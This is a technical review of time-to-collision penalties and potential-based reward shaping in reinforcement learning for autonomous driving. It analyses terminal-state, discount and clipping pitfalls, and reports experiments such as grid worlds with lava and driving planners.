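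These agents were rewarded too little for moving. One of the designs, LORD, penalizes scenes that resemble an undesirable description, and its agent averaged 0.17 km/h. A second version, which adds a reward for speed, averaged 18.9 km/h and completed 67% of its routes without a collision, though its average speed at impact rose from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h. Removing the part of *DriveMind*'s own reward that covers speed, lane position, heading and stability reduced the average speed from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h.

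An agent may therefore be nearly stationary for reasons other than a TTC penalty. The penalty is a more likely cause if the agent moves freely on an empty road but stays behind slow vehicles. A designer can't tell these cases apart using only the average speed over all routes.

### Changing one part of the reward at a time

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, report a more controlled experiment. They started from one partly trained planner and continued training it with four versions of a progress bonus. A path received the bonus only if it passed the checks for collisions, drivable area, TTC and comfort. The bonus was

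λ × EP × (2 − EP)

on top of PDMS, with λ set to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. Everything else stayed the same, and they judged all versions by the original PDMS.

The bonus makes the TTC check matter more. At λ = 0, a path with full progress scores 1 if it passes all the checks and 0.583 if it fails only the TTC check, a difference of 0.417. At λ = 1, the path that passes scores 2, so the difference grows to 1.417. If training on the TTC component had been making the planner drive better or worse, more than tripling this difference might have had a visible effect.

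The final scores were 88.74 without the bonus, 88.75 at λ = 0.5, 88.84 at λ = 1 and 88.72 at λ = 2. These differences are probably too small to mean anything, because Ma and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of −0.34 to 0.41 for a 0.03-point difference between two other systems. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of TTC from the effects of the other three checks or the bonus for progress, which works against caution.

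For each scene, the planner proposes eight paths, and this stage of training scores each path by its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Because each episode has only one decision, a potential-based term would add the same amount to all eight rewards. Subtracting the average would cancel that amount, so the term would not guide learning.

Ma and colleagues also tried plain safety penalties, subtracting up to 1 point for a collision and up to 1 point for leaving the drivable area. Applying the penalties in the stage that trains positions raised the average amount of these failures from 0.0567 to 0.0575 per scene, and applying them in the stage that trains the car's heading raised it to 0.0585. With the heading-stage penalties, the number of scenes with a collision failure fell from 204 to 201 out of 12,146, but the number with a road failure rose from 497 to 522. Neither change in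 PDMS was statistically significant after correction for two comparisons. The penalties did not make the planner measurably safer, at least when added to PDMS, which already penalizes the same failures.

The *CaRL* experiments by Jaeger and colleagues compare their simple route-completion reward with a common design that sums separate terms for speed, position and heading. The simple reward continued to work well with larger training batches, while the summed reward did not. This is a good argument for simple rewards, but the simple reward still contains a TTC factor, so the result doesn't show that removing TTC helps.

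To isolate a TTC term, researchers would have to train the same agent with the term at several weights, keep everything else fixed and compare the results under the base reward. None of these experiments does all of that:

| Experiment | What changes in the reward | TTC isolated? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, safety terms | Two TTC penalties and a steering penalty | No, three terms change together |
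| Chen and colleagues, training on PDMS | Imitation is replaced by the whole score | No |
| Ma and colleagues, progress bonus | A bonus that depends on TTC and three other checks | No |
| Ma and colleagues, safety penalties | Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | No, TTC is unchanged |
| *Beyond Policy Support* | Nothing, only the learning method varies | No |
| *DriveMind*, earlier designs | The whole reward | No |

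The experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, and about four more training runs could complete it. Training one agent with only the forward TTC penalty would separate its effect from that of the other two terms, and training a few more at weights such as 2, 20 and 60 would show where the base return starts to fall. Their agent with all three terms needed about 146 hours on a graphics processor to reach an average safe distance of 200 m, so four such runs would take roughly 600 hours, not counting repeats to measure chance variation.

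## How can a time-to-collision term be rewritten to restore the guarantee?

A designer can keep time-to-collision (TTC) in the reward without changing the optimal policy. The rewritten term subtracts points when TTC falls and, unlike a plain penalty, gives them back when it recovers. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Cap TTC at the threshold, so that every higher value, including infinity, counts as the threshold itself.
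2. Use the penalty as a potential. For a threshold of 3 s and a largest penalty of 3 points, this is Φ = −3 · max(0, (3 − TTC)/3).
3. At every step, add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the base reward.

This potential is 0 at 3 s or more and falls steadily to −3 as TTC approaches zero. The same rewrite works for any bounded penalty that depends only on the state. A fixed penalty of c points becomes a potential of −c below the threshold, and a ramp based on the gap becomes a potential based on the gap. Penalties such as log(TTC/7) and −1/TTC have no lower limit, so they need a second cap. Treating every TTC below 0.1 s as 0.1 s keeps the logarithm from falling below −4.25 and −1/TTC from falling below −10.

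### Four seconds of low TTC

Suppose TTC, measured once a second during the overtaking manoeuvre, is ∞, 2.4, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and ∞. With γ = 0.99, the added rewards are as follows.

| TTC before and after | Φ before and after | Plain penalty | Rewritten term | Rewritten term, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ → 2.4 s | 0 → −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.594 | −0.594 |
| 2.4 → 1.5 s | −0.6 → −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.885 | −0.876 |
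| 1.5 → 1.8 s | −1.5 → −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.312 | +0.306 |
| 1.8 → 2.1 s | −1.2 → −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.309 | +0.300 |
| 2.1 s → ∞ | −0.9 → 0 | 0 | +0.900 | +0.865 |
| Total | | −4.2 | +0.042 | 0 |

The discounted total is exactly zero before rounding. The undiscounted total is slightly positive because the car loses points first and regains them later, when they are discounted more, and the extra 0.042 offsets that discount.

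In the undiscounted truck example, the plain penalty lowers the return of overtaking from −21 to about −25. Following still returns −30, so overtaking remains the better policy, but the order would reverse if the largest penalty were raised from 3 points to more than about 6.4. The rewritten term leaves overtaking at −21 however large the potential is. It also doesn't reward a parked car for waiting or give a car in dense traffic an incentive to end the drive early.

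The rewritten term does not correct the base reward, however. Following the truck at 3 m still yields a return of −29.2, compared with −30 at 30 m, because the base reward alone gives the shorter gap a higher return. A designer who wants the car to keep its distance has to include that preference in the base reward.

### What the potential may depend on

Φ has to be a function of the state, because otherwise the potentials of the intermediate states would not cancel. The policy does not need to have access to Φ.

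Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grid worlds while seeing only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around them. One of their potentials was minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, calculated from a map the agents never saw. The cancellation happens along every path, whatever the agent knew when choosing it. The expected return of a policy that acts on a limited view therefore changes only by minus the average potential at the start, apart from a small remainder if time runs out. Similarly, a driving agent that receives only camera images can train with a TTC the simulator calculates from exact positions and speeds.

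With several vehicles nearby, the lowest TTC to any of them is also a function of the state. It can jump from 1.5 s to infinity when the car changes lanes, and the car then gets all its points back in one step. If the program skipped the term whenever there was no vehicle ahead, the car in the trace above would never receive the final 0.9 points, and every overtake would carry a small penalty.

TTC along the car's proposed path is not a function of the state, because two proposed paths in the same state can have different TTC values.

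### The same discount factor in the term and in training

If the term uses a factor g while the agent trains with γ, the added reward splits into two parts:

gΦ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (g − γ)Φ(next)

The bracket is the exact potential-based term, and nothing cancels the remainder. Leaving γ out of the formula means g = 1, so with γ = 0.99 the remainder is 0.01 × Φ(next), one hundredth of the plain penalty. Its discounted total over the trace is −0.041. Even on an endless drive, the total can't exceed 3 points in magnitude, because the remainder is at most 0.03 per step and 0.03/(1 − 0.99) = 3. By the earlier bound on lost return, omitting γ lowers base return by at most 3 points.

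The opposite mismatch is more awkward because it gives the agent a small reward for danger. If a designer raises the training discount factor to 0.999 but leaves 0.99 in the term, the remainder is −0.009 × Φ(next). This is positive when TTC is low, because Φ is then negative. At a TTC of 1.5 s, the agent gains about 0.014 points per step.

A mismatch can also arise when the simulator updates more often than the agent chooses an action. Suppose the agent chooses an action every half second, discounts once per choice, and receives the sum of five rewards calculated 0.1 s apart. If each shaping reward includes γ, the term discounts five times as often as the agent does. The program should instead calculate the term once per choice, from the states at the start and end of the half second.

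Clipping individual rewards also breaks the cancellation. Suppose the training program limits every reward to between −1 and +1. A car whose TTC suddenly drops from 3 s to 0.5 s should lose about 2.5 points, but it loses only 1. If TTC then recovers over five steps, the car gets back about 0.5 points per step, or 2.5 in total, so it gains about 1.5 points by getting into danger quickly and leaving it slowly. The program should clip the base reward before adding the shaping term.

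### The potential of the last state

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how the end of an episode can undo the guarantee. Let U be the discounted base return of an episode with N steps. After the potentials in between cancel, the shaped return is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy influences where and when the episode ends, so if Φ(s_N) is not zero, the middle term is an extra reward for ending in one state instead of another.

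Grześ illustrates this with a state from which the agent can go to either of two goals. The first goal gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The current state's potential is 0, so the shaped rewards are

first goal: 0 + 1000γ  second goal: 100 + 10γ

The second goal is better under the base reward, but the first has the higher shaped reward whenever 990γ exceeds 100, which is when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost all driving agents are trained with a higher discount factor than that.

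Setting Φ(s_N) to zero, whichever state the episode ends in, restores the guarantee. The two goals are then worth 0 and 100 again. If another episode passes through the same state and continues, the state can keep its usual potential in that episode.

In earlier work, Grześ proposed making the last shaping reward zero, which sounds similar but does not work. Without that reward, the sum stops one step earlier and leaves γ^(N−1)Φ(s_(N−1)), so the policy can still gain by choosing which state comes second to last. A driving program makes this mistake if it stops calculating the term once the simulator reports that the episode is over. A car that arrived with a TTC of 2.1 s would then lose the 0.9 points it should have got back.

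When several agents learn together, a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can also create an equilibrium that the original game did not have. Grześ uses a game in which the first of two agents chooses between a safe route, worth 9 points to both, and a risky one. On the risky route, both get 10 points if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose differently. Choosing differently is not part of any equilibrium, since the first agent would do better on the safe route. Now suppose this outcome has a potential of 25, all other potentials are zero and there is no discounting. The outcome is then worth 15 points to each agent, more than any other, so it becomes an equilibrium.

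### Why a crash can earn 1.5 points

The terminal rule has an odd consequence for TTC. A car that crashes from a state with Φ = −1.5 moves to a state with Φ = 0, so the term gives it

0.99 × 0 − (−1.5) = +1.5

The 1.5 points only cancel the earlier penalties for falling TTC. If TTC falls from infinity to 2.4 s, then to 1.5 s, and the car then crashes, the three added rewards are −0.594, −0.885 and +1.5. Their discounted values are −0.594, −0.876 and +1.470, which sum to zero. The total for the completed overtake was also zero, so the term favors neither outcome. The base penalty of 1,000 points for the crash still applies in full.

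Braking hard enough to make TTC infinite in one step would also have earned 1.5 points. Letting it recover slowly earns 0.312 at first in the trace and the rest later. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe the same pattern in a grid world where stepping into lava ends the episode. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into lava halfway along the route adds about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal adds about 0.12. The discounted shaping totals are equal over the whole episode, so lava is never the best choice, although they observed more deaths early in training.

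A designer might remove the oddity by giving crashes the lowest potential, −3, instead of 0. The last reward would then be 0.99 × (−3) + 1.5 = −1.47. This has the same effect as keeping the potential at 0 and raising the crash penalty by 2.97 points. The change is sensible if the designer thinks the penalty is too low, but it changes the objective, so it belongs in the base reward.

Adding 3 to the potential of every nonterminal state doesn't help either. Φ then runs from 0 to 3, so a crash from a TTC of 1.5 s gives −1.5, while arriving safely on a clear road gives −3. The last reward is still 1.5 points higher for the crash, and as before, the earlier rewards offset this difference.

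### Time limits

Grześ counts the end of a time limit as a terminal state because the episode also stops there. If it were not counted as one, then without discounting, a car at a TTC of 1.5 s when time runs out would permanently lose 1.5 points. The car would then have an incentive to be parked or on a clear road at that moment.

Whether to set Φ to zero depends on what the learner does with the last state. If the time limit belongs to the task and nothing counts afterwards, Φ should be zero. Many programs instead use a time limit only to restart the simulation. They then add the learner's own estimate of the return from driving on, as if the episode had continued. That estimate is already shifted by −Φ(s_N), because the agent learned it from shaped rewards. Keeping the usual potential in the last step cancels this shift:

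γΦ(s_N) + γ(V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)) = γV(s_N)

Here V is the value of continuing to drive under the base reward. If the program set Φ to zero and also added the estimate, a car at a TTC of 1.5 s would receive about 1.5 points too many, and the agent would learn that low TTC is valuable near the time limit.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential when an episode reaches their limit of 324 steps. If the episode is treated as finite, this leaves a remainder of at most γ³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential. With the TTC potential, the remainder would be at most 0.15 points for a drive of 300 one-second steps. It could reach 0.66 points in a 15 s scene with ten steps per second, and the full 3 points without discounting.

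These rules are easy to test. For every episode that ends in a crash or an arrival, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards should equal −Φ(s₀), whatever happened on the way. A missing γ, a skipped last step or a clipped reward will make the sum differ from this value.

### HPRS, a potential for a whole driving task

At least one published method, HPRS, builds a driving reward around a potential, but it uses distance instead of time-to-collision. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues introduced it in a 2021 preprint, *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, and published an extended journal version, *HPRS*, in 2025. They state in both versions that the method preserves the optimal policy.

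The designer sorts requirements into three classes: safety requirements, which must always hold; the target, which the car has to achieve; and comfort requirements, which should hold as often as possible. Each requirement gets a score r between 0 and 1 in every state. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others fall gradually as the violation gets worse. The potential Ψ is the sum of all scores, each multiplied by the scores of every requirement in a higher class.

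In one task, a car follows another around a track. There are two safety requirements (hitting neither the walls nor the leader), one target (completing a lap) and four comfort requirements. Two of these keep the car between 1.5 and 2 m from the leader, and the others ask for gentle steering and smooth control. If nothing has gone wrong halfway round the lap, the potential is

Ψ = 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4.5

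If the car then leaves the preferred distance and that score falls to 0.4, Ψ falls by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same error a tenth of the way round would lower Ψ by only 0.06, because the progress score multiplies every comfort score. After a collision with the leader, Ψ is 1.

Steering and changes in control are actions, so Ψ is a function of the state only if the state includes recent actions. The agents' input does include their last three actions.

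The reward in both versions is R + Ψ(next) − Ψ(current), without γ. Berducci and colleagues prove the result for the undiscounted case, where this form is correct, but the agents trained with γ = 0.99. The printed formula and the proof also make no exception for terminal states. The proof subtracts Ψ from the value of every state, whereas a learner gives terminal states a value of zero, so the two agree only if Ψ is zero in terminal states.

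The effect of the terminal states is easiest to see without discounting. The base reward is 1 for a completed lap and 0 otherwise. Ψ is 2 at the start of the lap and 7 at the end of a lap in full comfort.

| Outcome | Base return | With the printed formula | With Ψ = 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap completed in full comfort | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| Time runs out halfway, in full comfort | 0 | 2.5 | −2 |
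| Collision with the leader | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The last column differs from the base return by the same 2 points in every row, as the guarantee requires. The printed formula changes the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy always gets halfway before time runs out, and another completes the lap with probability p and otherwise hits the leader. Under the base reward, the second is better for any p above zero. Under the printed formula, it is better only if 6p − (1 − p) exceeds 2.5, so p must be above one half. The printed formula is therefore a different objective, and the proof does not apply if the software follows it as printed. Most people would still prefer the formula's ranking, since the base reward has no penalty for a crash.

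The missing γ matters more here than in the TTC example because the base reward is small. Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Ψ(next) to the exact form, and the comfort scores account for up to 0.04 points of that per step by the end of the lap. The track is 13.5 m long and the leader drives at about 1.5 m/s, so a lap takes about 90 decisions at ten per second. Over the lap, the comfort part of the extra reward totals about 1 point after discounting, compared with about 0.4 points for the reward at the finish.

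Setting Ψ = 0 at terminal states without also restoring γ would make matters worse. A car just short of the finish line would receive 1 − 7 = −6 points for crossing and 0 for waiting. Even if it lost the 7 points later at the time limit, discounting would reduce that loss to less than 1 point. In the exact form, the car loses 0.07 points for each step it waits, which removes the incentive to wait.

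Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with other rewards on this task and on driving alone around a track. The table gives the share of test drives that completed the task without a safety violation.

| Reward | Driving alone | Following a leader |
|---|---|---|
| HPRS | 73% | 99% |
| Reward designed by experts | 74% | 97% |
| Requirements with equal fixed weights | 69% | 73% |
| Requirements with weights falling by class | 75% | 81% |
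| One score for a logical formula of the whole task | 32% | 12% |

HPRS did as well as the expert-designed reward and needed no weight tuning. Its advantage over fixed weights was clear only in the vehicle-following task. Berducci and colleagues treat that comparison as a test of the changing weights, and it does not measure how much the potential form contributed.

A further experiment removed the comfort requirements. In the car-following task, the car controlled its speed and steering smoothly 78% of the time with the requirements and 41% without them. With the requirements, it also met one of the two distance limits more often (90% instead of 61%) but the other less often (55% instead of 85%). With an exact potential-based term, comfort could not have made any policy better or worse in the long run. The improvement must therefore come from how the agents learned or from the departures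 from the exact form, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Berducci and colleagues also tested the policies on physical F1TENTH vehicles, one-tenth-scale racing cars with a laser scanner, after training them in a simulator that randomly varied the sensor noise and motor response. One car drove smoothly around a track, and another followed a leader at a comfortable distance. These demonstrations did not include crash rates or a comparison of rewards on the real cars, so the numerical evidence comes from simulation.

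### When a whole path gets one score

An agent trained on a score such as PDMS makes one decision per episode, so the rewritten term adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the score of every path in a scene. If the scene begins with a TTC of 1.5 s, a path that brakes early and one that lets the TTC fall to 0.5 s before swerving both receive 1.5 extra points, so the term cannot help the agent choose between them.

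Calculating the term at every moment along the path doesn't help distinguish safe paths from unsafe ones, because the rewards still add up to −Φ(s₀) if the potential is zero at the end of the path. If the designer keeps the usual potential there, the totals differ, but they depend only on the TTC at the last moment. A path whose TTC drops to 0.5 s and recovers gets the same total as one that stays clear throughout, if both end with the same TTC. The final TTC also becomes part of the objective, so the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

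A potential-based TTC term can guide an agent only through the states between its decisions, so the agent must make several decisions in each episode. The agent in *Beyond Policy Support* chooses its path in chunks of 32 steps. With γ = 0.99 per step, the rewritten term for one chunk would be 0.99³² × Φ(end of chunk) − Φ(start of chunk), where 0.99³² is about 0.72. If TTC fell to 1.5 s and recovered within the 3.2 s of a chunk, the term would be zero and the agent would get no signal about the drop.

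## Does a rewritten term still help learning?

The 1999 theorem compares the returns of whole drives, but learning algorithms usually work with rewards over shorter stretches. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for training neural-network policies, evaluates actions using single-step rewards and short sums of them, often after the rewards have been rescaled. A potential-based term can change these rewards, their sums and the rescaling without changing the optimal policy, so it may speed up learning, slow it down or make no difference.

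### Short sums and an untrained critic

PPO trains two networks. One is the policy, and the other, called the critic, predicts the return V(s) from each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the critic's error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

To judge an action, PPO adds up the errors at that step and later ones, multiplying the error l steps later by (γλ)^l, where λ is between 0 and 1. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analysed this sum, which earlier work had proposed. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error 40 steps later counts for about 9% of its size, compared with 67% under discounting alone. At ten decisions a second, 40 steps take 4 s, which is how long time-to-collision (TTC) stays low when the car overtakes the truck. PPO may therefore count most of the points lost as TTC falls but few of those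 regained as TTC recovers.

A well-trained critic removes this distortion. Under the shaped reward, the correct prediction is V(s) − Φ(s), and with that prediction the term cancels within every step, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar show:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Once the critic has learned V − Φ, the errors are the same as without the term, but until then they differ. In the overtake traced earlier with one step per second, the discounted shaping rewards sum to zero, but with a critic that predicts 0 everywhere, they sum to −0.19 under PPO's weights. Overtaking therefore looks slightly worse at first than it is.

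Many programs divide rewards by a running measure of their spread, so a shaping term that increases the spread also shrinks the crash penalty. Because this measure changes during training, the shaping terms cancel only approximately. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists such normalisation among the features of current training programs that can determine whether an optimality guarantee still holds.

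### Crossing a line of lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much these effects matter in 160 PPO runs. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line with a single opening separates the two corners. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and entering the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with shorter routes earning more. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and sees only 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

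The two main potentials were minus the straight-line distance to the goal and minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both were −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A third was the straight-line potential lowered by 0.118 in cells next to lava. As a control, some agents received an improvement-only bonus based on the straight-line potential. Each combination of task, view and added reward had ten runs of 3 million steps with identical PPO settings. The researchers registered the main comparisons in advance.

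The table gives the results on the lava task. Success is the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over all of training. Early deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Added reward | Success, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 | Success, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% | 0.44 | 18.7% |
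| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 53.3% | 0.45 | 58.2% |
| Straight-line, lower beside lava | 0.47 | 56.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0.79 | 43.0% |
| Improvement-only bonus | 0.00 | 7.7% | not tested | not tested |

The shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both views. It also beat the unshaped reward, but the difference was barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success.

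The unshaped agents' failures explain this pattern. They soon learned to avoid lava, and after about 100,000 steps most of their failures were episodes that ran out of time. In 88% of those, the agent never crossed the line of lava. It needed to find the opening, which is on the shortest path to the goal, whereas a straight path may lead into the lava.

On the wall task, the unshaped agents already had success rates of 0.89 and 0.94, so a potential could improve little on them. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential reduced success to 0.82, a statistically significant drop, and three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned the task. A potential can therefore slow learning even when the program implements it correctly. In the registered comparison, the size of the view had no detectable effect on the benefit of shaping.

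All 20 runs with the improvement-only bonus failed, ten on each task. The agents moved in loops in almost every episode. Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 points. Repeating this forever earns about 2 points after discounting, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. These agents also had the fewest early deaths of any group, presumably because they circled away from the lava. So a low crash count during training can come from a policy that never reaches the goal, as with the parked car.

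### Why untrained agents step into lava

Halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5, a step into lava adds 0.5 points. Staying in place adds 0.99 × (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0.005 points per step, which also totals 0.5 if the agent stays forever and rewards are discounted by γ alone. But PPO's weights shrink faster, by a factor of 0.9405 per step. With those weights and a critic that predicts zero, staying is worth only 0.005/(1 − 0.9405), or about 0.08 points, so stepping into lava appears about six times as good as staying.

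The base reward does not correct this at first. An agent that dies loses only the chance of reaching the goal, and an untrained agent has rarely or never reached it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a related problem in tasks that reward only the goal. With a terminal potential of zero, differences in return do not reflect how close the agent came to the goal, so shaping gives no lasting push towards it. The paper's method therefore keeps nonzero terminal potentials, although Grześ showed that they can change the optimal policy.

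*Reward Machines* (2020) had already described agents' attraction to bad endings. In its example, an agent has to fetch coffee, and the task ends if it breaks a decoration. The shaping term adds 0.9 or 1 point when this happens.

Lowering the potential next to lava did not remove this attraction. An agent loses 0.118 points when it enters such a cell and regains them when it leaves, even if it steps into the lava. The opening is also in the same row as the lava, so the lower potential covers the only way through. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that success differed by 0.02 from success with the ordinary straight-line potential (p = 1.0), and the early death rate was no lower.

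Of their potentials, this one is most like a TTC potential. Both are low near danger and contain no information about the route. An agent that has to overtake must pass through low-potential states, just as the grid agent must pass close to the lava.

### From lava to crashes

Unlike the lava task, most driving designs include an explicit crash penalty. In the truck example, a crash at a TTC of 1.5 s adds 1.5 shaping points and subtracts 1,000 base points, so an untrained agent still receives a large negative reward on the last step. The reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* subtracts 50 points for a collision, and its TTC ramp goes no lower than −1. If a designer turned that ramp into a potential, the agent would still lose at least 49 points on the last step. More generally, the shaping term cannot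 make the crash step's reward positive if the crash penalty is larger than the potential's greatest depth and the other rewards on that step aren't positive.

The lava result carries over more directly to a driving reward given only for a safe arrival, like the one in *Driving Beyond Privilege*. Crashing then adds shaping points that nothing offsets, while braking adds the same points more slowly. Suppose a car at a TTC of 1.5 s brakes so that TTC rises evenly to 3 s over 2 s, or 20 decisions. With PPO's weights and an untrained critic, the braking counts for about 1 point, while a crash counts for 1.5 at once.

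One part of the comparison fails because the grid agent can stand beside the lava indefinitely, whereas a car closing on a truck at a TTC of 1.5 s has to brake or steer. The early death rates therefore can't be used to estimate crash rates in driving, even for a reward without a crash penalty.

The plain TTC penalty does not keep an untrained car from colliding either. The intersection paper says it adds the 50 points because collisions can still happen despite the penalty, particularly early in training. An agent has to try actions before it can learn which ones lead to low TTC, and some of those trials end in a crash.

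### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding the same constant to Φ in every nonterminal state doesn't change the differences in Φ between those states or the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding the constant can still determine whether an agent learns in the available time.

Their argument looks at the first time a Q-learning agent tries an action. If all estimates start at Q₀, the update moves the action's value towards r′ + γQ₀, where r′ is the shaped reward. The value rises only if

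r′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

The agent repeats an action if its estimated value rises above that of the untried actions, and tries another if it falls below. Ideally, a step to a higher potential raises the estimate and a step to a lower potential reduces it. A constant base reward can prevent this. If estimates start at 0 and the reward is −1 per step, even a step to a higher potential can lower the estimate, because the shaping reward is too small to offset the −1.

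Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential increases every nonterminal reward by b. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r removes the mismatch, where Q₀ is the starting value estimate and r is the constant base reward. Müller and Kudenko tested three starting values with several shifts in a grid world that rewarded only the goal. Only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. In an earlier test, they used the true optimal values as the potential, which is the best possible guidance. Agents whose estimates started at 0 or 0.01 converged within 100,000 steps, but those that started at −1 or 1 did not.

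The drawback of the shift is that it adds reward at the end of the episode. In the version of the grid with −1 per step, γ was 0.95, so the matching shift for estimates starting at 0 was 1/(−0.05) = −20. Every ending then gave about 20 extra points, including the end of a time limit, where Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero. Some runs learned quickly, but others got stuck returning to a place where time had once run out.

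Someone designing a driving reward could easily do the same. With the truck example's −1 per second and γ = 0.99, the matching shift is −100, and a crash adds back at least 100 points. A crash penalty of 1,000 outweighs this, but with a penalty of 50, the agent would gain about 50 points on the last step. The optimal policy would be unchanged, but an untrained agent would have a strong incentive to crash.

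Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 point per step, shifts with b at or below zero sped up learning, and those above zero ruined it. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point per step, it solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1, the predicted value, worked best. The Mountain Car runs did not get stuck at bad endings.

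Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential for a different purpose. In the three shortest-path runs that never learned, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, because a negative potential gives a small reward for every step spent waiting. They added 1 to the potential, which turned this reward into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed, and average success was 0.61, below the 0.94 of the unshaped agents. The step into the goal now subtracted almost a full point, which may have hidden the reward for arriving. The cause of the loops remains unknown. One possible cause is that a critic with a small view cannot learn V − Φ, since Φ depends on the agent's position on a map the critic does not see. A car that learns from camera images could have the same difficulty with a TTC whose exact value is available only in the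 simulator.

### Mixed results on other tasks

In an earlier study of a simulated running robot, the main benefit of potentials was instead less variation between runs. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested three common posture bonuses, for upright orientation, body height and symmetrical joints, either directly or as potentials. Over ten runs each, the potential version learned only slightly faster, but its variance between runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct bonuses and 2.03 with neither.

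The potentials were also much less sensitive to their weights than the direct bonuses were. Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times the tuned value. Large direct bonuses made the robot hold the requested posture but run less well, while the potential version kept working over most of the range. For a driving designer who does not know the right weight for a TTC term, this may matter more than slightly faster learning. However, Jeon and colleagues tested a slightly inexact form. They left γ out of the shaping term because the exact version made learning unstable, and this leaves one hundredth of the direct bonus in the objective.

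The safety method in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to avoid breaking a safety rule and lets it replace the main policy's risky actions. An automaton with 22 states tracks the agent's progress towards breaking the rule. In one grid world, Goodall and Belardinelli tested two potentials, each added to the cost that the backup policy minimises. The potential calculated automatically from the automaton made learning less stable and led to a suboptimal result, while the one based on the number of steps back to the automaton's initial state made learning more stable and reached the optimum.

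The two potentials differed more under a simpler method that subtracts a weighted penalty for violations from the reward. The first produced a policy that was safe but earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and reward. The second potential is infinite in states that break the rule, so the theorem for bounded potentials does not cover it. Its success on this one task does not show that an exact potential-based term would have done as well.

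Reward shaping may not help PPO much even when the potential is exact. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a trading game with a known solution and takes the exact optimal value as the potential. The expected shaped reward is then zero for the best action and negative for any other, so each step's reward already indicates how good the action was. Over five pairs of runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. It also made per-step rewards about 75% more variable. The interval includes zero, so the gain is not reliable, but five pairs are too few to rule out a useful one.

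### Choosing the size of a TTC potential

The optimal value function also suggests how negative a TTC potential should be. In the truck example, one overtaking attempt in 1,000 ends in a crash under the best policy, so the risk lowers the value of the dangerous states by only about 1 point. The potential of −1.5 at a TTC of 1.5 s is therefore about the right size for a skilled driver's expected loss. An untrained agent that crashes in half of such situations loses nearly 500 points on average, which the potential barely reflects.

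A deeper potential gives a stronger warning but can discourage overtaking. With one decision per second, PPO's weights and an untrained critic, overtaking looks about 2.3 points better than following before the agent has experienced a crash, because it shortens travel time. If the low-TTC period comes at the start, the original potential reduces this advantage by 0.19. A potential 12 times as deep, reaching −36 at a TTC of zero, would cancel it. Overtaking would still be optimal, but PPO would begin by making it less likely and might then collect too few overtakes to correct the critic's predictions.

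A TTC potential is also zero whenever TTC is 3 s or more, so it cannot help an agent that has not learned to move or to find a way past slow traffic. The lava results suggest that such an agent needs a potential that reflects the route, such as the negative of the expected remaining travel time given the vehicles ahead. The designer can add this to the TTC potential because the sum of two potentials is also a potential.

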